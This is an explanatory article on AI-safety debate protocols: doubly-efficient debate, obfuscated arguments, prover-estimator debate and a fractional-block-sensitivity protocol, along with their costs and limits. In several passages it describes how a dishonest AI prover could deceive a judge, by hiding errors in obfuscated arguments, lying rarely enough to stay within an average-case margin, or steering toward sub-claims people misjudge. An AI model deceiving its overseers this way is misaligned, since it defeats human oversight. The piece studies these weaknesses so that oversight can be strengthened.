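Alice can also propose her own solution, such as a plan for the caffeine review, together with a justification. The agreed instructions then specify how to check it. The time limit applies only once Alice has the solution, so the work of finding it doesn't count. If she proposes a bad plan, Bob can win even when a good plan exists, so his victory shows only that her plan fails.

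During training, people answer the judge's questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without those people after training and trusting Alice's answer unless Bob objects. This is safe only if training has taught Bob to find the errors that matter.

### Why one wrong step needs an opponent

Some arguments fail because of a single small error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post by members of the team, adds the case of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained great power by slipping a few key phrases into laws he drafted. Random checks would probably miss errors like these, but a competent opponent could point them out.

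*How to Avoid Debate* gives the corresponding results for a single prover. If a computation's result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, the judge can check it with a number of questions roughly proportional to 1/ε. If ε is 1%, that means a few hundred questions rather than one per step. But the paper cites a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check nearly all of them.

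In the 2023 protocols, an honest prover can beat a far more powerful opponent if it can carry out the agreed instructions itself. But those instructions include predicting people's answers, and the theory assumes that the provers can do this very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether approximate predictions would be enough, and what happens if people answer some questions wrong.

### When people disagree

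People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so in their main protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a human answer as random, as if the judge had asked a randomly chosen person. This makes the result of the whole computation random too. Alice claims that the result is "yes" with probability at least 2/3. If she is wrong, the probability is below 1/3.

The provers determine the result of each step with the same shared random draw that stops Alice from choosing the outcomes of coin tosses. Alice states the probability that the result is 1 ("yes"). She then writes 1 if the fractional part of the sum of the two random numbers is at most that probability, and 0 otherwise. Bob then either accepts the step or stops the debate.

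Suppose Alice says that 75% of people would find a study flawed, and the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, so the fractional part is 0.43. This is less than 0.75, so Alice writes 1 and discards the study.

If Bob stops the debate there, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who say "flawed" with Alice's 75%. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and Bob wins otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the last entry as the answer without asking anyone.

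Bob can challenge only the stated probability, not the outcome of the draw, because a fair draw sometimes gives an unlikely result and Alice shouldn't lose when it does.

### How small errors add up

Alice's probabilities can't be perfectly accurate, and tiny errors at many steps could add up to a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much such errors can change its result. If no individual probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than *K* times that amount.

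Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of combining people's answers. The average isn't very sensitive to small errors, but the parity (whether the number of "yes" answers is odd) can be extremely sensitive to them.

Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no", so the number of "yes" answers is zero and never odd. If each person instead had a 0.1% chance of answering "yes", the number would be odd about 43% of the time. Changing each person's probability by 0.1 percentage points has changed the result by 43 points, so *K* is at least 430. If the computation instead reported the answer of one person picked at random, the same change would move the result by only 0.1 points, and *K* would be about 1.

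Even a majority vote can have a fairly large *K*. If 1,001 people are almost evenly split, raising each person's chance of saying "yes" by 0.1 percentage points raises the chance of a "yes" majority by about 2.5 points, so *K* is about 25. For a vote among *T* people, *K* is proportional to the square root of *T*. The protocol reduces the judge's work only when *K* grows more slowly than that, so it isn't guaranteed to help with close votes.

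### Twenty million answers

The protocol needs very precise estimates. If every stated probability is within 1/(150*K*) of the truth, the Lipschitz condition ensures that the final probability is off by less than 1/150. To enforce this, the judge compares each stated probability with the share of people who agree, and rejects it if the two differ by 1/(600*K*) or more. When *K* is 1, that is about 0.17 percentage points, so if Alice says 75%, the share has to be between about 74.83% and 75.17%.

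Measuring a share this precisely takes many answers. The number in the original paper, which is the same in the version that the team presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, is

*r* = 192 × (150*K*)² × log 100.

The proof uses the natural logarithm, so log 100 is about 4.605. With *K* = 1, *r* is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. The number grows with the square of *K*:

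| *K* | Largest difference allowed | Answers needed for one disputed step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/600 | 19.9 million |
| 2 | 1/1,200 | 79.6 million |
| 10 | 1/6,000 | 2 billion |
| 25 | 1/15,000 | 12.4 billion |

At ten seconds each, 19.9 million answers would take about 55,000 hours. For a close vote among 1,001 people, settling one disputed step would take more answers than there are people on Earth.

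In the theory, 19.9 million answers counts as a constant because it does not depend on the length of the argument. But it can exceed the number of answers the debate saves. If every step in the million-step example were a human judgement, people could carry out the whole computation with 1,048,576 answers and get the right result with probability at least 2/3. The debate guarantees a probability of only 3/5, and one disputed step can require 19 times as many answers. With *K* at 1, the protocol saves human effort only for computations with more than about 20 million human judgements.

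Repeating the debate improves its accuracy but multiplies the work. If the right side wins each debate with probability 3/5, the majority verdict of about 135 independent debates is right 99% of the time.

These figures are larger than necessary because the proof uses a fairly loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same guarantee with 32 in place of 192, which reduces 19.9 million to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean with different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt. The judge has to collect answers only if Bob stops the debate at a step of human judgement, which should be rare if both provers have learned to play well.

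The honest provers may have to do far more work than the judge. In the proof, they estimate each probability by repeatedly simulating a person's answer. With *K* at 1 and a million steps, each prover must simulate about 80 million answers per step, or 8 × 10¹³ in total. A model that could output accurate probabilities directly would avoid most of this work.

### Arguments too long to write down

The 2023 protocols apply only to arguments that a person could check by reading them in full, given enough time. The full argument must have polynomial length, and the provers must work through all of it.

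An AI system may reach an answer in far fewer steps than a person would need to check it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes steps that the AI can judge from steps that a person can judge. For example, a model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that takes it almost no time to use, but justifying the shortcut to a person could mean going through much of that data.

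Computer scientists generally expect that any physical computation can be broken into simple steps with only a polynomial increase in length. A person still might not be able to check the result, because a polynomial can be enormous. The post's example is *n*¹⁰⁰, which is 10¹⁰⁰ steps when *n* is only 10.

One solution is to debate the short version and expand only the part in dispute. Suppose the provers have learned a shortcut that replaces 1,024 human-judgeable steps with one AI-judgeable step. The million-step example then becomes 1,024 blocks of 1,024 steps. Alice writes down the result of each block. Bob says that block 684, which contains step 700,000, is wrong. Alice writes out the steps in that block, Bob names the wrong one, and the judge checks it. Alice has written 2,048 results instead of 1,048,576.

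More levels would save even more. If each step expanded into 1,024 smaller ones through four levels, Alice would write about 4,000 results instead of 10¹².

But this works only if Bob can tell which block is wrong. Alice might state results for blocks that the shortcut can't handle. If exactly one result is wrong and neither prover knows which, Bob has to expand all 1,024 blocks to find it, and the saving disappears. The interval argument about *N* works the same way, with each interval as a block. Expanding only the disputed part of an argument therefore brings back the obfuscation problem, which writing out the whole argument had avoided.

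*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which interval contains a factor of the product. If the copy can't answer, Bob may continue the debate with his own number, whose factors he knows. If the copy answers correctly, he has to name one of Alice's original claims.

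This works only if Bob can create similar questions with known answers and Alice cannot tell them from the real ones. Otherwise, she could answer "I don't know" to Bob's test questions while still claiming to know the answers her argument needs.

Bob can't always create such questions. Suppose the task is to find a text that, when added to a given text, produces a hash of all zeros. Bob can't easily make a solved example, because he would have to solve the same kind of problem himself. If the required hash can vary, he can choose the added text first and calculate the resulting hash, which gives him a question he can already answer.

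The team didn't find a useful general definition of when two questions are similar enough for this test. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later developed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's claims instead of having to name the false one.

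## Replacing error-finding with probability estimates

In prover-estimator debate, Bob only estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer could still reasonably say that the code probably doesn't work, and an honest programmer can respond with tests.

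Bob gives only probability estimates and makes no counterarguments. Alice, not Bob, chooses which sub-claim to debate next. UK AISI lists as an open problem how to bring back counterarguments without bringing back obfuscation.

The first version of the protocol, from June 2025, had an error in a definition that its main theorem relied on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version on 23 July 2026 with different rewards and guarantees.

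### One debate, round by round

Alice starts by answering the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has six steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* sub-claims.
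3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw picks one combination, and an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns it into a verdict on the current claim.
5. The judge compares the verdict with Bob's earlier estimate. If Bob said 40% and the verdict is "true", the difference is 0.6. Alice gains that amount if she said "too low" and loses it if she said "too high". She gets nothing if she said "about right".
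6. Alice picks one sub-claim to debate next, along with Bob's estimate for it.

After *d* rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim, and the judge compares that answer with Bob's estimate in the same way. As in cross-examination, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this check.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum, and the stakes rise by a factor ρ (rho) each round. The human check has a weight of 1, the round before it 1/ρ, the first round 1/ρ^*d* and the opening reward 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

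### An honest argument

Suppose Alice claims that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the agreed rule is that most of three studies must show it. Two of them do. The debate has one round and ρ is 2, so the opening reward has a weight of 1/4 and the round a weight of 1/2. The table gives Alice's average payoffs for three of Bob's strategies:

| What Bob does | Opening reward | Round | Human check | Total |
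|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answers throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 40%, then gives the true answers about the studies | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Says 40%, then gives estimates for the studies that fit | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the second row, Bob contradicts himself. His answers about the studies imply that the drug works, so his estimate of 40% was 0.6 too low, and Alice gains half of that.

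In the third row, Bob keeps his estimates consistent. To justify 40%, he has to say there is a 60% chance that one of the two good studies doesn't show the effect. He splits this doubt evenly, giving each study a 70% chance of showing it. Alice picks one, and a person reads it and confirms that it does, so Bob's estimate for that study was 0.3 too low.

Because the stakes rise, Bob loses more by lying than he gains. If his opening estimate is off by some amount, he saves that amount times 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on the opening reward but later loses at least that amount times 1/ρ^*d*, which is ρ times as much. Bob therefore does best by telling the truth, and Alice gets 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

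### An argument with a hidden error

Suppose Alice claims that a program with ten functions is correct. Both provers know from a failed test that exactly one function has a bug, but neither can tell which.

Bob gives the program a 0% chance of being correct. His joint estimate is that exactly one function is faulty, so each has a 90% chance of being correct. These estimates are consistent with his 0%, so Alice gains nothing from the round. She also gets no opening reward, because the draw always comes out "no".

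In the remaining case, the human check, Alice picks a function and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the function is correct, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if she has picked the faulty one. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. If she says "too high" instead, the gains and losses swap and the average is still zero.

The same calculation works for any number *q* of sub-claims. Alice gains 1/*q* with probability 1 − 1/*q* and loses 1 − 1/*q* with probability 1/*q*. If a second round splits the chosen function into ten lines, Bob gives each line a 1% chance of containing the bug, and Alice still gains nothing on average.

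Using probability estimates also defeats the false claim that the 617-digit number *N* is prime. Bob runs the primality test, gives the claim a 0% chance of being true, and gives each of the *q* intervals a 1/*q* chance of containing the factor. Alice could profit only if she knew something about where the factor is.

### How much small errors can matter

The number ρ describes how fragile an argument is, meaning how much small errors in Bob's estimates for the sub-claims can add up to a larger error about the main claim. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever his probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the truth (1 for a true sub-claim, 0 for a false one), the agreed rule gives the wrong verdict with probability at most ρε.

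In the drug example, ρ is 2. If Bob's estimate for each study is off by at most 5 percentage points, the majority verdict is wrong at most 10% of the time. In the program example, ρ is 10 because all ten functions have to be correct, so a 10-point doubt about each one can add up to certainty that the program is faulty. In general, according to Li and colleagues, ρ is *n* when all *n* sub-claims must be true, but only 4 for a large majority vote in which two-thirds of the sub-claims are true.

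The 2025 definition applied "within ε of the truth" to conditional probabilities, such as the chance that study 2 shows the effect given that study 1 doesn't. The July 2026 correction applies it to marginal probabilities, the chance that each study, taken on its own, shows the effect.

The difference matters when Bob's doubts are linked. Suppose three studies all show an effect, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But Bob could instead give a 10% chance that all three are wrong together. Each study still has a 90% chance of being right, so Alice can gain no more than before by challenging one of them, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time.

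In this second case, Bob says that study 2 is certainly wrong if study 1 is wrong. The 2025 definition didn't cover this case, because that conditional probability is as far from the truth as possible. That definition could also require ρ to be less than 1, so that errors shrank from one level to the next. Once Bob can correlate his doubts about different sub-claims, errors don't have to shrink, and ρ is at least 1 for any argument that false sub-claims could overturn.

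### Why an honest prover needs stability

Suppose all ten functions are correct, and Alice says so. Bob can still give the program a 0% chance of being correct and claim that exactly one function is faulty. Alice picks any function, a person confirms that it's correct, and Alice gains 0.1.

If the designer sets ρ to 2, Bob pays Alice 0.25 if he is honest but only 0.1 if he lies, so he does better by lying. If the designer sets ρ to 10, the honest payment falls to 0.01, and Bob pays ten times as much if he lies. Fragile arguments can therefore still work, but the reward for a correct answer becomes very small.

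This example also shows how the protocol distinguishes an honest argument from an obfuscated one. Bob gives the same estimates in both cases, and a single debate usually ends the same way, with the person finding a correct function and Alice gaining 0.1. But a dishonest Alice occasionally loses 0.9. It therefore takes many debates to distinguish the two, and more as arguments become more fragile.

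Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, an honest Alice may not be rewarded, so the protocol can fail to identify the right answer. But the limit on a dishonest Alice applies even if her argument is unstable and its sub-claims can't be checked.

A designer can, however, make a fragile argument more stable by supporting each claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, ten studies that all use the same faulty data could produce a majority for a false claim.

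UK AISI adds that most real arguments probably have at least one unstable point. For example, Alice may have to interpret a vague question before she can offer evidence, and if she misinterprets it, all her evidence is irrelevant. The 2025 theory assumes that everyone, including Bob, already knows the fragile parts of the computation, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

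### Estimates that Alice can't fault

In the program example, Bob's estimates work because Alice knows no more than he does. If she had reason to suspect function 3, she could choose a different function and say that 90% was too low. Bob would then have to lower his probability for function 3 and raise the others.

In general, Alice must be unable to distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced a version of this idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). They consider a model that gives probabilities for real events, such as whether a patient will recover. The model meets their standard if no efficient test can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using its probabilities, so no such test can refute the model from observations.

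In debate, a test is a function *f* that looks at the question, a set of answers to the sub-claims and Bob's stated probabilities, and gives a score between −1 and 1. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test that Alice could carry out with a few calls to her own abilities,

|average score with the true answers − average score with answers drawn from Bob's estimates| < δ,

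where δ is a small number. Both averages are over many questions.

In the earlier example of the distant digits of π, an estimate of 50% is always wrong, but Alice can't show this with any test because she can't predict the digits.

Alice's payoffs are tests of this kind. In each round, her gain depends on how Bob's new estimates compare with his previous one. If she can't distinguish the new estimates or the previous one from the truth by more than δ, she gains less than 2δ on average. Adding the limits for the *d* rounds, the human check and the opening reward gives an upper limit on what she can win by lying.

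### A Bob that exists but can't be built

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable estimates exist by correcting bad ones step by step, a method called online gradient descent:

1. Bob starts by giving each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers the same probability.
2. The procedure looks for a test by Alice whose average score differs by at least δ between the true answers and Bob's.
3. If the true answers score higher, Bob raises the probability of combinations that score well on that test. If they score lower, he reduces it. He then adjusts the numbers so that they are valid probabilities again.
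4. The procedure repeats until Alice has no such test left.

A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of corrections. The constants in the proof give a maximum of 9 × 2^*q*/δ², which is 7,200 with three sub-claims and δ = 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on how many strategies Alice could choose from.

The finished Bob is a list of these corrections. To answer a new question, he goes through the list and calls Alice whenever a correction uses one of her tests. He doesn't need true answers at this point, and his size depends on the number of corrections rather than the difficulty of the question.

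But nobody can run the procedure that produces the list, because Step 2 compares Bob's estimates with the true answers. The debate is supposed to find those answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that computing them would take exponential time. UK AISI suspects that any general procedure would need exponential time, but nobody has proved it.

The proof therefore shows that a fairly small Bob could compete with his opponent, but it doesn't show how to find him. Training would need another way to find him, and Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that a simplified version of the protocol did not lead small language models to argue truthfully.

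The construction also assumes that Bob can use everything Alice knows. In the comments on the 2025 post, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that both provers have the same heuristics in the theory, as if they were copies of one model. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from Bob if Bob can also see her context or reasoning. He said this would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

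### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has one part for each prover:

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can split the question into ρ-stable sub-claims at every level and knows the answer to each one. She then has an honest strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(*d*+1), plus a margin η. His size is O(*q* 2^(3*q*) *n* *d*²/η²), where *n* is the length of the question in bits.

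Bob's size is the number of gates in a circuit, each of which may call Alice.

With one round, ρ at 2 and η at 0.01, an Alice who is always right can expect to score at least 0.25. Against a strong enough Bob, an Alice who is right on 60% of questions can expect at most 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.01, or 0.16. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average score to tell whether training has worked. If she averages 0.24 against such a Bob, she must be right on at least 92% of questions. The inference fails if Bob is weak, because a dishonest Alice could then score just as well.

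Together, the two parts imply that Alice answers correctly on nearly all questions in a Stackelberg equilibrium where she commits first. If η is at most ε/ρ^(*d*+1) and the conditions for completeness rarely fail, she is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions, or fewer than one in 20 when ε is 1%.

This is an average over questions, so it doesn't show whether the answer to any particular one is right. Alice might say that each of 1,000 programs is correct when ten have bugs that neither prover can recognise. Bob can then give every program a 99% chance of being correct, and her ten mistakes go uncaught. She could even lie, if she did so rarely enough to stay within the margin, and one of those lies could conceal a dangerous flaw while the average remained good.

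Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues have since found a different protocol that avoids this limitation for the same class of problems.

Charlie Steiner, another reader of the 2025 post, pointed out that Alice could exploit the human check by steering toward sub-claims that people consistently misjudge, since she writes and selects them. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to evaluate a large set of human judgements, so it can go wrong if people's biases would make the full evaluation go wrong. However, he thinks some protocols could be made robust to certain kinds of systematic error.

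### The cost of splitting claims widely

Bob's size grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims:

| Sub-claims per round (*q*) | Combinations of answers (2^*q*) | Factor in Bob's size (2^(3*q*)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 512 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10⁹ |
| 20 | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁸ |

The proof multiplies three factors of 2^*q*. The number of corrections grows in proportion to 2^*q*, each correction adjusts 2^*q* probabilities, and Bob has to write out all 2^*q* of them. The 2025 theorem had only two factors, so for ten sub-claims (*q* = 10) the corrected figure is about a thousand times larger.

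Stability helps most when claims are split into many sub-claims. Suppose each claim has nine supporting sub-claims, of which eight are true, and a majority decides. Four of the eight would have to be false to change the verdict, so ρ is 2. After six rounds there are 9⁶, or 531,441, possible final claims. If Bob chose at random which sub-claims to pursue, training might need that many debates before he caught one error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that with prover-estimator debate the number grows like ρ^*d* instead, which in this example is 2⁶, or 64.

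However, each of those debates needs a very large Bob. An honest Alice's expected payoff in this example is 1/2⁷, or 1/128, so η must be much smaller than that to separate her from a dishonest one. If η is 1% of her payoff, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ gates for every bit of the question, before any constant factor. Checking all 531,441 final claims would take far less computation but more human time, since each debate needs only one human judgement.

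Bob's size compares better with the size of the full argument when the argument is very deep, because each extra round multiplies the number of final claims by nine and Bob's size by only about four. In general, Bob's size grows more slowly than the full argument only if ρ² is less than *q*.

These figures are upper bounds from one method of proof. A language model that had learned to give sensible probabilities might need far less computation. UK AISI asks whether researchers can remove any of the factors or prove that they are unavoidable.

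### Does this solve the obfuscation problem?

Beth Barnes, who led the experiments that exposed the problem, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving in 2025. She praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break large arguments into parts. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, somewhat misleading.

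Barnes mainly argued that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, in which she and Christiano couldn't tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that also depend on every step. Rejecting both kinds keeps the judge from being fooled but loses the honest arguments. She noted that the 2025 definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

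The corrected definition no longer excludes such arguments, but the reward for them is very small. In the million-step example, every step matters. Splitting the computation in half 20 times gives a ρ of 2 at each level, so an honest Alice can expect a reward of only 1/2²¹, less than one part in two million. Training on such arguments again takes about a million debates, or about one per step. Barnes's objection therefore still holds for the arguments she had in mind. The protocol is still better than rejecting everything suspicious, because it can reward large arguments that remain sound despite a few errors.

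Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related problems, questioned Barnes's assessment. He thought the result should matter to most people who knew about obfuscation, since it shows that the problem affects only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way.

Irving agreed with her overall assessment. He said that later experiments on debate had been too small to detect obfuscation and that his team wanted to run more studies with people and build datasets that test for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that provers could write mathematical sub-claims as formal proofs for a computer to check, and use probability estimates for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

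Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. It may rarely arise in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a protocol might be able to recognise when the provers could find a flaw if one existed, as with the proof that the primality test works.

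To find out how often stable arguments exist, Pfau proposed debates on questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The provers can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest prover can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would probably use. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

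## Limiting how much hangs on one sub-claim

In prover-estimator debate, Bob must assign probabilities to Alice's sub-claims, and nobody knows how to build a Bob who does this well enough. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of arguments without them. Bob only has to work out how strongly Alice's conclusion depends on each sub-claim, then pick one to check.

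In one example, Alice, an AI agent, has written a social-science paper in which she claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 published papers on the subject.

### The rules

Before the debate, the parties agree on a rule for combining sub-claims (here, a majority vote), a number of rounds *d*, and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. Alice answers the main question yes or no. Each round then has three steps:

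1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims and says whether each is true. If the agreed rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the conclusion she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and it becomes the next claim.

After *d* rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

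### A majority of 99 papers

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A majority is 50, so if her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption and at least 17 of her 66 reports are false. Bob doesn't know which ones, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false one. He ignores the 33 papers that Alice counts against the assumption, because correcting a mistake there could only help her.

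If Alice counts only 50 papers in favour, a single false report is enough to make her conclusion false. Bob's chance of picking it is then only 1 in 50. For a majority vote, ρ is the number of papers in favour divided by the number of false reports needed:

| Papers Alice counts in favour | False reports needed | ρ | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
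| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

If the parties limit ρ to 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers, since 65 would give 4.06. An honest Alice with only 60 papers on her side would lose, even though her conclusion is right. She could claim six more papers than she has, but Bob would pick one of those six 9% of the time, so she needs a different argument to be sure of winning.

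Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction. They think people should distrust an argument that relies on many uncertain human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong.

### Fractional block sensitivity

For other ways of combining sub-claims, Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would reverse her conclusion. In the example, any 17 of the 66 favourable papers form a sensitive block, and every sensitive block contains at least 17 favourable papers.

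The measure is the solution to a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. This one gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of at least 0:

The objective is to maximise the sum of all *w*(*B*) while keeping the total weight of the blocks containing each sub-claim *i* to at most 1.

A dishonest Alice can best hide her errors by picking one sensitive block at random, in proportion to its weight, and giving false answers there. If the weights add up to ρ, each of her answers is false with probability at most 1/ρ, so when ρ is large she can reach a false conclusion while each answer is almost certainly true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a split is ρ-stable, as prover-estimator debate requires, exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

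Every linear program has a dual, a second program that has the same optimal value here. The dual gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of at least 0:

Minimise the sum of all *t*(*i*), such that in every sensitive block, the weights of the sub-claims add up to at least 1.

Bob chooses one sub-claim to examine, picking each with probability equal to its dual weight divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, so their weights sum to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks one of the false answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

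In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 favourable papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of 0, for a total of 66/17. Alice hides her errors best by choosing evenly among all groups of 17 favourable papers, which also gives 66/17. Since the totals match, neither side can do better.

The measure comes from research on how few bits of an input a checker must read to confirm a function's value. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing weight into blocks and the second as spreading weight so that it hits every block. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits Tal with proving that the two programs give the same value.

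Three other rules show how ρ depends on the form of the argument:

- **Every sub-claim must hold.** Each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself, so every weight is 1 and ρ equals *q*. With 99 sub-claims, Bob finds a single error only one time in 99.
- **One true sub-claim is enough.** If Alice says that exactly one is true, every sensitive block contains it, so ρ is 1 and Bob always picks it. One error can overturn this argument too, but Alice has nowhere to hide it.
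- **A dataset must be genuine, and at least two of three analyses of it must be correct.** If Alice says all four sub-claims are true, the best weights are 1 for the dataset and 1/2 for each analysis, so ρ is 2.5. Bob picks the dataset 40% of the time and each analysis 20%. He has at least a 40% chance of finding an error, whether the dataset is fake or two analyses are wrong. If he picked all four equally often, he would find a fake dataset only 25% of the time.

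Bob can show the judge that a split is too sensitive by presenting weights for the first program. For example, if Alice counts 50 papers in favour, Bob points out that each paper is a sensitive block by itself, which gives a total of 50.

Finding the weights may be hard for a complicated rule, because 99 sub-claims can form about 6 × 10²⁹ blocks. For a majority vote, symmetry gives the weights immediately. By comparison, Bob's size in prover-estimator debate includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which would be about 10⁸⁹ for 99 sub-claims.

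### How often Bob catches a false claim

If Alice's answer to the main question is false, some of her answers about the sub-claims must be false too, because the agreed rule gives the right conclusion when all the answers are right. Correcting those answers would reverse her conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice starts the next round defending another false claim, and the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, a false claim reaches the person with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. If Alice breaks a rule, she loses earlier.

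This proof doesn't assume that either prover can find the errors, so it also covers obfuscated arguments. Bob only needs to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, whereas in the 2018 protocol he had to know which sub-claim was false.

With ρ at 4 and three rounds, Bob catches a false claim at least once in 64 runs on average. An honest Alice wins every run if she can answer every sub-claim and keep her splits within the limit, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. The number of runs needed to catch a false claim with 99% probability depends heavily on the limit:

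| Limit ρ, with three rounds | Minimum chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 35 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 293 |
| 10 | 1/1,000 | 4,603 |
| 99 | 1/970,299 | about 4.5 million |

Splitting every claim into 99 sub-claims for three rounds gives 970,299 possible final sub-claims. With a limit of 4, people judge only 293 of them. Alice answers 297 sub-claims per run, or at most 87,021 across all runs. With a limit of 99, sampling would take more human judgements than checking every final sub-claim once.

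### Why sampling is close to the best possible

Li and colleagues also prove that a checker always needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρ^*d*, assuming that human judgement is a black box and that each final sub-claim comes down to a different question. If 99 sub-claims all came down to the same question, a single answer would settle them.

In the proof, Bob and the judge act as one checker. They see the full tree of sub-claims, exchange any messages they like with Alice, and ask the human-judgement oracle *m* questions. Every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ.

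At the top level, some sensitive block must receive at most a 1/ρ share of the checker's questions. Each sub-claim in that block has a sensitive block of its own that receives at most a 1/ρ share of the questions about that sub-claim, and so on down the tree. Following these blocks to the bottom gives a set of final answers that receives at most 1/ρ^*d* of the questions, yet changing all of them would reverse the main conclusion. The checker can detect that change only by asking about an answer in the set, which happens with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

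To be right with probability 1 − ε whether or not those answers change, the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions. If every split in three rounds has 66 of 99 sub-claims in favour, ρ is exactly 66/17, just below its limit of 4, and ρ³ is about 58.5. A checker that is right 99% of the time must therefore ask at least 58 questions. Bob's sampling needs 268 runs.

The bound counts both Bob's and the judge's questions to the oracle. Bob can predict the answers to his own questions, so people don't have to answer all of them. Li and colleagues note that the judge needs to ask only one question if Alice writes out the whole tree and Bob checks every final sub-claim, as in the 2023 protocols.

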